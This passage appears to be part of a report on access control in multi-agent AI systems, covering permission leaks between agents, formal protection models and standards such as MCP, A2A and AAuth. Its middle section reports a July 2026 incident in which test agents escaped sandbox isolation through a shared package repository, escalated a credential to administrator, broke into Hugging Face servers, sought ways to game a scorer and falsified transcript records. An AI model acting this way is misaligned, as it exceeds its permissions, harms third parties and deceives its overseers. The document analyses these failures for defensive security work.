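All of these methods assume that an agent works for one person or with one fixed set of rights. Silverlock considers an agent in a shared channel that serves both Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. If the agent works with Alice's authority, it might reveal revenue figures to Bob. If it works with Bob's, it cannot help Alice with that data.

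The cautious alternative is for the agent to use only what everyone in the channel may see. This protects secrets, but it quickly becomes restrictive as more people join. If each person can read 80% of the company's documents, and their permissions are independent, two people share access to 64%, five to 33% and ten to 11%. Real teams' permissions overlap more than this, but one new member with narrow access can still reduce what the agent can do for everyone else.

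Switching the agent's authority to match whoever is asking doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the agent may remember what it read for Alice. Stored answers are just as risky, since an agent that reuses Alice's summary for Bob bypasses his restrictions without making any forbidden request. Giving each person a separate agent would prevent this but would lose the shared context that made a common agent useful.

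Silverlock suggests labelling every document, tool result and stored answer with the authority under which the agent obtained it. The system would compare the labels with the rights of the person asking, before data reaches the model and again before an answer leaves it. It is hard to decide which label to give a new sentence that the model writes by combining several sources. A strict system could give that sentence the restrictions of every source the model had read, but then one revenue figure could make a whole conversation unavailable to Bob. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the problem from end to end.

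Leaving the decision to the model looks unreliable. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler situation, in which an agent works for one employee and writes to one recipient. The employee may read everything the agent finds, but the recipient should receive only part of it. Each of the 125 simulated cases normally had four items the recipient needed and four the agent should withhold. The table shows five of the nine models tested.

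| Model | Cases with any leak | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often but left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that passed on more of the useful material also tended to leak more. This pattern matters more than the exact rates, because the models are no longer the newest and the answers were judged by another model, which agreed with human reviewers 83–91% of the time.

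Limiting what the agent could read would not have helped, because the employee had a right to all of it and the agent needed to search it. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of cases with a leak from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also reduced the share of needed items it passed on from 93.0% to 81.0%. When users pointed the agent to relevant sources without first removing the sensitive ones, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled.

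## Does limiting each agent limit the group?

Suppose a company has a payroll agent that is allowed to read salary records and write to a shared notes folder, where it tells other agents when the month's payments have gone out. A mail agent is allowed to read the folder and send email so that it can write a weekly update for staff and suppliers. A reviewer would probably approve both sets of permissions. One month, the payroll agent adds a note explaining that a payment was late because an employee's salary had just risen to £61,400. The mail agent includes the note in its weekly update, and the salary goes to every supplier on the list.

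This leak didn't need an attacker, though an attacker could cause it deliberately by planting text. Both agents stayed within their permissions, so most of the controls described so far wouldn't have stopped it.

| Control | Effect in the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Checking each agent's identity | None, because both agents are genuine |
| Short-lived credentials | None, because the note outlasts the payroll agent's credential |
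| Narrowing at each hand-off | None, because neither agent passes a credential to the other |
| Smaller permissions for each agent | None, because each agent needs both its permissions |
| Rate limits | None, because the leak takes one note and one email |
| Labels that travel with the data | Blocks the email |
| A limit on the whole task | Blocks the email if both agents belong to the same task |

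A model that judged each email might also notice the salary, but it would have to recognise that the figure was confidential.

Under the strict labelling considered earlier for Alice and Bob, everything the payroll agent writes after reading the salary records counts as payroll data. When the mail agent asks for the note, the system can refuse, or it can supply the note and withdraw the mail agent's access to outside email, much as Silverlock's Trust Ratchet does within a run. But even a note containing only "payments finished at 18:00" gets the same label. If suppliers need that information, someone has to decide which facts may lose the label, and an attacker will try to influence that decision.

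A task-wide limit could stop any task that reads payroll from sending outside email. This works if one request starts both agents. If the payroll agent runs for the finance team on Monday and the mail agent runs for marketing on Friday, each task stays within its limit. A label stored with the note would still apply on Friday.

In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) named two kinds of transfer that reviewers tend to confuse. In a de jure transfer, a user acquires the authority to read information. In a de facto transfer, the user acquires the information itself, usually as a copy, and may never have any authority over the original. The mail agent never gained permission to read payroll, so a review of permissions alone would miss the de facto transfer.

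The quick route search described earlier would find this leak if it also followed data through shared folders, but it may find more leaks than anyone can fix agent by agent. If 40 agents can put confidential material in a folder, and 50 others can read the folder and send email, there are 40 × 50 = 2,000 leaking pairs, even though each of the 90 agents passed its own review. Splitting the folder in two would remove all 2,000.

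### Whether a permission can leak

In the payroll case, the permissions don't change. The problem is harder when agents start other agents and pass permissions to them, because the list of who may do what keeps changing. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether a computer could check such a system in advance.

Harrison and colleagues represented permissions as a table. Each row is a subject (a user or program that can act), each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then performs basic operations, such as adding a right, deleting one or creating a new subject. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before. They proved that no algorithm can correctly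 determine, for every starting table and set of commands, whether a given right can leak.

The proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one and holds its symbol as a right over itself. Commands carry out the machine's instructions, creating another subject when the machine needs more tape. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can predict in every case whether a right will leak.

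If a company lets agents create agents and grant them permissions, and lets its teams write whatever delegation rules they like, this proof implies that no tool can be guaranteed to check every system they build. The proof doesn't rule out checking a particular system, and some are easy to check. For example, if no command can add the right to send outside email, that right cannot leak, and a reviewer can see this by reading the commands. Harrison and colleagues said their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases.

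The model also suits agents because it covers every order in which the commands could run. A proof that a right cannot leak therefore doesn't require predicting what a language model will write. It holds whatever the agents do, as long as the software carries out the commands correctly.

Limiting the number of agents makes the question answerable, but answering it may still be hard. With ten agents, 20 objects and three kinds of right, the table has 600 entries, each present or absent, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, possible tables. Harrison and colleagues proved that even systems with no commands for creating anything can be as hard to check as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In the worst case, the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

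They did find an easier case, in which every command performs only one operation. But even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, as does starting a sub-agent and giving it a tool. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the original proof of how hard this case is and supplied a corrected proof. Their correction doesn't affect the general result.

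### The take-grant model

Researchers soon looked for a model restricted enough to check quickly. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) observed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, which informal arguments often miss. They studied the take-grant model, as did Lipton and Snyder (1977) in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. The model replaces arbitrary commands with four fixed rules. A subject with a "take" right over an entity can acquire any right that entity holds. A subject with a "grant" right over an entity can give that entity any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new subjects or objects, and remove rights.

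When every party is a subject, a right can leak to an agent if a chain of take or grant links connects that agent to someone who already has the right. The links can point in either direction, even though a grant link seems to carry rights only one way.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, includes an example that shows why the direction doesn't matter. Put in terms of agents, suppose an orchestrator can grant rights to the payroll agent but cannot take any from it. The orchestrator can still get the right to read salaries if the payroll agent cooperates:

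1. The orchestrator creates a new store and has both take and grant rights over it.
2. It gives the payroll agent the right to grant rights to the store.
3. The payroll agent grants the store its right to read salaries.
4. The orchestrator takes that right from the store.

If an orchestrator has a grant link to each of nine specialists, all ten agents are connected, and a right that any one of them holds can reach the other nine. A program can check whether rights can spread this way in time proportional to the number of agents, objects and links.

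This test assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder also worked out the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread, which he called conspiracy. The orchestrator above and the payroll agent must both act for the payroll agent's right to reach another specialist through the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had a take link to the payroll agent instead, it could take the right and pass it on alone. Giving orchestrators only grant links would therefore make an attacker's job somewhat harder.

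Getting two agents to conspire may not be much harder than hijacking one, because a conspirator in this sense can be honest. Snyder notes that the owner of a right "could be duped into participating" in its theft, and an agent that helpfully does what an orchestrator asks would count as a conspirator. An attacker might therefore need to hijack only one of the two agents.

The four rules leave out much of what real credentials do, including amounts, expiry times, and servers that can refuse a grant because of who is asking. The model will therefore show possible leaks that a real system would prevent, but adding those details could make the quick test unusable. The model is more useful as a first check on who could ever obtain which rights. Like the table, it tracks rights and not information, so it cannot be applied to the payroll case without Bishop and Snyder's distinction.

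### Secure parts in an insecure whole

In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each meet a strict definition of security, under which outsiders cannot infer secret inputs from public outputs, yet reveal secrets when connected. He also proposed a stronger definition that still holds when systems that meet it are connected.

Outputs that are safe on their own can reveal private information when combined, as another payroll example shows. Suppose one agent publishes a team's total pay for March, which is £41,200 for ten people, and another publishes the total for April, which is £45,700 for eleven. If nobody else's pay changed, the new employee earns £4,500 a month. The agents never communicated, and each total alone reveals little about any individual. A label wouldn't have helped, because the company had decided that totals were safe to publish.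 Preventing this requires comparing each new release with earlier ones.

Some combinations may still be safe, and some can be checked. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) studies a version of the problem in networks of computers approved to handle different classes of secret. The problem is whether an attacker could move data improperly across several approved computers without defeating any one that is rated strong enough to guard that data by itself. Suppose one computer handles top-secret and secret data, and another handles secret and confidential data. An attacker who defeats both could move top-secret data down to a confidential user, although a single computer handling both top-secret and confidential data would have needed a higher rating.

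When the classes form a simple ranking, the paper's method takes time that grows with CD² + LD, where C is the number of computers, D the number of data classes and L the number of links. With 100 computers, four classes and 300 links, it takes 2,800 units of work, compared with 4,000,000 for the best earlier method, which grew with C³D. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since a unit may take longer in one method than in the other. The check requires knowing every link and the class of all the data, but an agent network can gain a link while it runs, and its messages seldom arrive with a reliable class attached.

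### The case for a separate field

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that problems like these need their own field, multi-agent security, to study threats that arise or grow when agents interact, whether directly or by changing something they share. They give four reasons why examining agents one at a time fails. Agents have different private information, small disturbances can spread through a network, a group can act in ways that no member would alone, and anything agents share can be used for both cooperation and attack.

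Older fields each cover part of this problem. Cryptographers have long studied how parties who don't trust each other can compute something together, and how a network can tolerate members that lie, but their methods assume fixed protocols, whereas agents talk in ordinary language. AI security researchers have mostly studied single models. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also point out that companies often let agents use a person's or service's account, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent in a chain did what. Their agenda includes tracing where information came from, containing failures and designing safer places for agents to interact.

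The agenda involves two kinds of trade-off. The first is between security and usefulness. Free-form messages let agents handle unfamiliar tasks, but they can also carry secret coordination and planted instructions, much of which fixed formats would block. The second is between different kinds of security. For example, encrypting messages between agents would keep eavesdroppers out, but could also stop the company's own monitor from reading a hijacked agent's instructions.

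Schroeder de Witt and colleagues take an "anticipatory posture", describing threats that the structure of these systems allows but that people haven't yet widely observed. This is reasonable for a research agenda, but a company deciding what to fix first should separate those threats from the ones supported by evidence. Researchers have demonstrated leaks through shared files and self-spreading messages on real software, though mostly in controlled tests. In the July 2026 incident described below, agents also coordinated on a large scale without permission.

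There is much less evidence for the most alarming claim, that agents could coordinate in ways nobody could distinguish from ordinary conversation, even with a record of every message. Cryptographic theory and laboratory work support the possibility. The agents in the July incident were less subtle, and anyone who looked in the right place could understand their messages. It is still conjecture that agents could secretly collude to manipulate markets, or could draw countries into conflict at machine speed.

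### Limits on total authority

A sceptic could reply that ordinary limits already restrict groups, provided that someone applies them to the group. If Aᵢ is the set of actions that agent i may take, then n agents working together can take no action outside

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

Agents that call one another can combine their permitted actions in new ways, but they can't gain permissions that none of them had. If none of ten agents can send outside email, the ten together can't send it either. If they share a budget of £5,000, they can't spend £6,000.

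This argument is correct, but it covers only some rules. If every agent obeys a ban on a single action, so does the group, but a group can break a ban on a combination of actions even when each agent obeys it. For example, a payroll agent and a mail agent can each obey the rule "No agent may both read payroll and send outside email" while the pair does both. To work, the rule has to apply to every set of agents that can exchange information.

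Most companies need some agent to read payroll and some agent to send email, so they can't remove either permission. They have to keep the two agents apart, which requires knowing every way the agents could communicate. The argument assumes that companies know this and that software enforces each agent's limits without mistakes, but both assumptions failed in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

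Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The system worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and Hugging Face did not yet know which model it used. The attackers were the OpenAI agents mentioned earlier, acting during a test of how well models could exploit software flaws.

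According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent in the test, called ExploitGym, worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access and got software packages from an internal repository. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its products use, to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

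Many of the tasks may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22%) have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Agents working on impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. Some noticed traces of other agents in the package repository and began leaving messages there.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the study with a member of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer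 worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

#### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed that separate sandboxes would keep the agents separate, but every sandbox used the same repository, which wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. According to METR, the board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. As with the notes folder in the payroll example, each agent had a permission that looked harmless and that it needed for its work. But nobody at OpenAI had set up the repository as a place for notes, so labels on known files and messages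 would probably not have covered it.

The agents also shared a credential for the repository. In June, agents in an earlier run used a flaw in the repository to turn that ordinary credential into an administrator's. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July and blocked the known weaknesses, but agents soon found another way to leave messages. The repository was also part of the barrier between the agents and the internet. This one flawed component therefore connected the agents to one another and let them reach the internet, despite limits that had looked strict on paper.

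People had also wrongly assumed that they would recognise an incident when they saw one. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in the repository since May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the repository. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important the messages were, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

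#### What each agent did and what the group did

Limiting each agent's rate would have had little effect on the board. METR received about 1.2 million entries from it, an average of about 1,000 for each of the 1,200 agents. An agent that made all 1,000 in one day would have averaged about 42 an hour, below the rate allowed by even the slower of the two example token buckets described earlier. Some agents posted far more than the average, but a count across the whole repository would have been much easier to notice.

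The evidence from the attack is similar. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July. Spread evenly over 700 agents, that would be about 25 actions each.

METR also found that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. A lone agent would have lost its only chance to use the result, but on the board, agents with little budget left ran these experiments and others used what they learned. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly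 joined in, although the agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks.

This is the best evidence so far for the view of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that groups of agents pose problems of their own, but the agents never found a general way to defeat the scorer in the period METR studied. METR says more experiments would be needed to measure how much the cooperation helped. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

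The incident also supports the sceptic in some respects. Many of the group's actions were plainly harmful on their own, and a control on individual actions might have stopped them. OpenAI later ran its Auto-review system on a set of the recorded runs and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran both tests after it knew what had gone wrong, and it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for Auto-review. Still, the results suggest that a company shouldn't abandon controls on individual agents just because a group can do more than a single agent.

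The two reports appear to disagree about whether such a reviewer could trust its records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show one command while the computer ran another. These were small tests, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately use. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, but METR understood its transcripts to be the real record. A monitor for a group of agents would be safer with logs that no agent can alter.

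OpenAI concluded that least privilege, separation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that no single control should be considered fully reliable. An attacker should have to defeat several independent controls at the same time. After the incident, OpenAI put each workload in a stronger sandbox, initially blocked all outgoing network access and removed the package repository from that research environment. Removing the repository closed this channel for every agent, but it also meant agents could no longer use it to install software nobody had prepared for them.

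## Who enforces the limits when agents belong to different organisations?

OpenAI ran both the agents and the package repository, so it could close the agents' message board by removing the repository. A company whose agent calls another company's agent doesn't have that option. Inside one company, a single authority can issue a credential, check it at every step and revoke it. When the agents belong to different companies, each company has to decide whether to believe another's account of its agent's identity, what the agent was authorised to do and what it did.

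### One order across three companies

Suppose a manager tells their company's purchasing agent to buy paper from Northgate Supplies for at most £180. The purchasing agent sends the order to Northgate's agent, which asks a payment service to collect the money. Each of the three companies has its own authorisation servers and logs.

| Hand-off | What the receiver can usually check | How proof of the manager's grant can be lost |
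|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | The manager's login and role | The £180 limit may exist only in a chat message |
| Purchasing agent to Northgate's agent | That the request comes from the buyer's company | Northgate can't look up the manager's permission in the buyer's systems |
| Northgate's agent to payment service | That the request comes from Northgate | The service may receive nothing that the buyer has signed |

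If Northgate's agent asks for £280, the payment service may be able to verify only that the request comes from a genuine customer. The agent need not have been hijacked; it may simply have added a delivery charge. Token exchange could carry the manager's name and limit to the last step, but only if the payment service's authorisation server accepts tokens from the buyer's server, or from another server that accepts the buyer's tokens.

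Cancelling the order is no easier, because the buyer can revoke its own tokens but not a token that Northgate has already obtained from the payment service. If the two companies later disagree about what happened, an investigator will have three sets of logs, which may use different reference numbers for the same order.

The buyer could avoid much of this by giving the limit directly to the payment service before ordering. The service could then refuse any payment above £180, whatever Northgate's agent asked for. This fits OpenAI's advice that a payment service should enforce the payment limit itself. However, the buyer has to know in advance which service will be at the end of the chain.

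Before any of these checks, Northgate's server has to recognise the purchasing agent. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that offers its own identity service for agents, describes the usual method. Somebody registers each agent at each partner's authorisation server, exchanges a secret and manages that secret. Ten agents that each deal with 20 partners would need 200 registrations.

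Under a newer method, Client ID Metadata Documents, an agent's identifier is a web address where any server can fetch the agent's details and public keys. Ten agents would then need only ten documents. The method is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that may change or lapse, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) already recommends it. The method shows that whoever controls the web address published the keys, but not that the manager approved the order.

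### What frameworks and standards supply

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose broker was described earlier, also checked four widely used ways of building agents against their eight requirements. By default, the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them, and MCP met some.

The researchers ran only LangGraph, replacing the model with a script so that the result would depend on the framework and not on how easily a model could be fooled. LangGraph carried out the forbidden tool calls. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. Reading code is a reasonable way to find that a feature is missing, but it is easier to overlook something that way than by running an attack.

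None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add one, so the comparison shows only the frameworks' default behaviour. This still matters because many defaults remain in finished products. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. It found that, by default, none of them rechecked the actual details of a tool call, such as the amount of a payment, before running it.

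The ratings for MCP are less certain because the paper rates its authorisation rules twice, once among the frameworks and once among the standards, and the two sets differ on three requirements. The last column below compares them with MCP's authorisation page of July 2026.

| Requirement | Rating among frameworks | Rating among standards | MCP's authorisation page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | partly | partly | A user can authorise a client; no rules for chains of agents |
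| Each hand-off can only narrow authority | no | no | No such rule |
| Stolen credentials are unusable | partly | partly | A token works at one server only, but for anyone who holds it |
| Credentials are short-lived | yes | yes | Servers must refuse expired tokens; no maximum lifetime |
| Keys change automatically | partly | no | No rule |
| Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly | partly | no | No rule |
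| Complete, tamper-evident record | no | partly | No rule |
| Decisions are made outside the model | partly | partly | The server checks the token, if authorisation is in use |

The disagreement may come partly from whether features of OAuth, which MCP builds on, count as features of MCP. Either way, the main finding holds, because MCP's page has no rule for narrowing authority, or recording where it came from, as it passes between agents.

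None of the nine standards and credential types in the comparison met all eight requirements. Only SPIFFE, which gives each program a cryptographic identity, fully met the requirement for automatic key changes. But SPIFFE operates within a single enterprise's trust domain, as Hardt notes in *AAuth Protocol* (2026), so it doesn't help the purchasing agent prove its identity to Northgate.

Dantuluri and Sundi also found no standard way to combine the pieces as their broker does. But the broker relies on one party to issue and check every token, so the buyer, Northgate and the payment service would first have to agree on whose broker to use.

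### MCP's rules cover one connection at a time

Authorisation is optional in MCP. When a server uses it, the central rule is that a token for one MCP server must not work at another. The client names the server when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token was issued for it. The server must not accept or pass on any other token.

Suppose Northgate takes orders through an MCP server. Under this rule, Northgate can't present the buyer's token to the payment service. The rule prevents a dishonest supplier from using the buyer's token elsewhere. Northgate has to obtain a different token for the payment service, but MCP's authorisation page doesn't specify how that token should refer to the buyer's, which leaves a gap in the record of the manager's grant.

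The July 2026 revision made it harder to confuse one authorisation server with another. Before login, a client must now record the expected server. If the response names a different one, the client must stop before sending the code it would exchange for a token. Otherwise, a malicious server might obtain a code meant for a legitimate one. Authorisation servers don't yet have to identify themselves in every response, though a future revision will probably require it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, clients also must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials at another.

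*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, counts six such refinements and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. It concludes that companies can extend their existing identity practices. That seems right for one client and one server, but it is less convincing for the paper order, where the difficulty is connecting two separate authorisations.

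Tabata also welcomes the revision's clearer rules for long tasks, but these rules let an agent's authority grow. If a token doesn't allow an action, the server can name the missing permission. The client then asks for a new token with that permission and all those it requested earlier. An agent that reads stock levels, then places orders, then reads invoices could end up with all three permissions, even if it no longer needs the first. The user or authorisation server can refuse each request, but nothing in this process removes a permission, whereas Silverlock's Trust Ratchet would.

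The revision documents a common way to attach a trace identifier to each MCP request, which may help companies that use it match the three sets of logs for the same order. The identifier doesn't prove that anyone authorised the order.

### A2A can request approval but doesn't define it

A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026. AGNTCY explains that a remote agent must check the caller's authority for every operation on a task, so one customer cannot read or cancel another's order. The check must come before the agent reveals whether the task exists. An agent's owner can also sign its Agent Card so clients can confirm that it came from the web domain it claims, but a signed card can still contain the exaggerated claims or hidden instructions described earlier.

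Version 1.0.0 also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authority it lacks. If delivery brings the paper order to £195, Northgate's agent can pause and ask the purchasing agent for approval. The purchasing agent can then pause its own task and pass the request on until it reaches the manager. The manager then knows both the original purpose and the exact action requested several steps later, and needs both to make a good decision.

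A2A doesn't define what the manager's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The working draft of the next version warns agents not to treat the pause itself as permission. It also warns them not to assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task, unless another rule allows it. The buyer and Northgate therefore have to agree whether the manager's approval covers a single £195 charge or any reasonable delivery charge.

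A2A requests are also hard to check with fixed rules because they have no field for the skill the caller wants to use, whereas an MCP request names the tool. The receiving agent infers the skill from the text, which might be as vague as "please sort out order 4417".

AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation in a fixed format. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may already do, since otherwise a caller could gain authority just by claiming it. The receiver would still have to check the work it actually does, because a hijacked caller could declare a stock check but ask for a refund in the text of its request. AGNTCY presents this only as an illustration, and nobody has registered such an extension.

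AGNTCY's own service issues an Agent Badge, a signed credential that contains the agent's card. An outsider can verify the badge without a prior relationship with the agent's owner. AGNTCY distinguishes this verification from trust, since a valid badge shows where an agent came from but the receiver still has to decide whether to trust the issuer.

AGNTCY also sets out what a token for one task should contain:

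- the agent's identity and the task's number;
- the permitted actions and resources;
- limits on passing authority to others;
- a key that the holder must prove it has;
- a short lifetime.

This would supply most of what the paper order lacks, but AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet.

### AAuth asks the person's server about every step

AAuth is a more ambitious proposal by Dick Hardt of the online identity company Hellō. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Its eleventh revision is dated 25 September 2026 and expires in March 2027.

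Under AAuth, every agent signs its requests with its own key, so it doesn't need to register with each company beforehand. A "person server" acts for the person behind the agent. It records what the person has agreed to, oversees the task and keeps a log. A separate "access server" can apply the resource owner's rules.

The paper order would work roughly as follows:

1. The purchasing agent gives Northgate a token that the manager's person server helped to authorise.
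2. Northgate needs the payment service, so it goes back to the same person server. It shows the purchasing agent's token as evidence of whom it is acting for, and signs the request with its own key.
3. The person server compares the payment with the task the manager approved, and can ask the manager if anything is unclear.
4. If the person server agrees, and any access server for the payment service does too, Northgate receives a token for that service.

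This addresses the hand-off where proof was most likely to be lost. The manager's side can decide on Northgate's request to the payment service, which the buyer would otherwise never see.

Unlike the first view, however, AAuth does not require each hand-off to narrow authority. Hardt gives the example of a flight-booking service that asks a payment processor to charge a card. Neither the user nor the first agent could make that charge directly, so requiring later authority to be a subset of theirs would block a legitimate purchase. This is a good objection to strict narrowing, since the booking service adds authority of its own. But the amount could still be limited even where the type of action is new. For example, the payment processor could charge the card on the booking service's authority and still respect a £180 limit from the user.

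AAuth also leaves the chain of earlier agents out of its tokens. Hardt removed it because a payment service has no relationship with agents two or three steps back and cannot judge them. Including them would also reveal the person's tools to a company that doesn't need to know. For similar reasons, the person server should give each company a different identifier for the same person, which makes it harder for companies to match their records about that person.

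SEAGENT's rules would refuse a request that had passed through an untrusted agent. Under AAuth, the payment service couldn't refuse it for that reason, because only the person server would have enough information to do so. The draft by Prasad and colleagues instead adds signed records of earlier actors to tokens.

AAuth allows only one level of sub-agents, and the parent must request every token for them. If somebody revokes the parent's authority, the next request fails, but tokens the sub-agents already have can remain valid for up to an hour.

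The person server checks each step against a "mission", a plain-language description of the task. Hardt argues that earlier attempts to write such permissions in machine-readable form failed to scale across companies because everyone had to agree on what each term meant. A person can decide whether a step fits the mission, or an AI system can decide for them. AAuth in effect applies the second view at the boundary between companies, and an AI judge there would have the weaknesses already described. The mission can include a list of approved tools, but AAuth doesn't enforce that list for tools the agent uses locally.

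*AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, a critique of an earlier draft, casts doubt on whether independent systems can enforce the same mission consistently. It also notes that revoking a mission cannot guarantee that running work stops, but it still describes AAuth as a cleaner basis for agents than OAuth, especially for chains.

### How much of this is in use

The available figures are a better guide to how widely developers use MCP than to how often agents call agents at other companies. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits quadrupled in the first seven months of 2026. One company's automated systems can download the same kit thousands of times, so download counts don't show how many companies use it. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting growth, because it created MCP and benefits from its popularity.

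Zhou and colleagues, whom Dantuluri and Sundi cite, studied 7,973 MCP servers on the live internet and found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. Some of these servers may not need authentication, such as one that provides public weather data. But the researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

The study predates the July 2026 revision, which may prevent some of those flaws. Still, better rules for chains of agents will do little to help a company whose server doesn't follow the existing rules for a single connection.

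### Standards, gateways, registries and contracts

Common standards would let any two companies check each other's credentials. There are three proposals for such standards: Hardt wants a new protocol, AGNTCY wants to add task-specific permissions to A2A, and Tabata expects existing OAuth practice to meet much of the need. Payments look like a sensible place to start, because companies already broadly agree on what a payee, an amount and an expiry date are. They would find it much harder to agree on a machine-readable form of an instruction like "sort out the restocking".

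NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre has a project on identity dating from September 2026. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, so any results would still depend on developers adopting them or large customers demanding them.

A company can install a gateway without waiting for its partners. Lin (2026) argues in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that somebody still has to validate credentials, choose which Agent Cards to trust and restrict which remote agents are reachable. Lin writes for API7, which sells gateways, and Dantuluri and Sundi's employer sells a product that includes one. The advice is sound, but a gateway enforces only its owner's rules on traffic that passes through it. The buyer's gateway could block an order to an unknown supplier, but it couldn't detect Northgate asking the payment service for £280.

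Registries help a company distinguish the real Northgate from an impostor. AGNTCY favours a version in which organisations publish badges to shared "identity nodes" and no single authority issues every identity. But a registry entry is little evidence that an agent will behave well, since Northgate's agent could have a valid badge and still overcharge.

Contracts can cover matters that no protocol settles, such as who pays if an agent overcharges, how quickly a partner must disable a revoked agent, and when the partner must hand over its logs. But a contract usually has to exist before the first call, which conflicts with letting agents find suppliers at run time. A marketplace could solve this by making every member accept the same terms, but companies would then depend on the marketplace to enforce them.

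All these arrangements can concentrate control. The operator of a dominant registry could decide which suppliers' agents can find customers, and the operator of a shared gateway could read much of its customers' business. AAuth's person server would have information on every step of every task it oversees, and Hardt lists it as a high-value target. An attacker who took one over could presumably approve harmful requests for everyone who relied on it.

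Hardt keeps the person server separate from the access server because the two represent different parties. A payment service with its own access server can still refuse a payment that a compromised person server has approved. But access servers are optional in AAuth, and a payment service that leaves the decision to the person server would lose this check.
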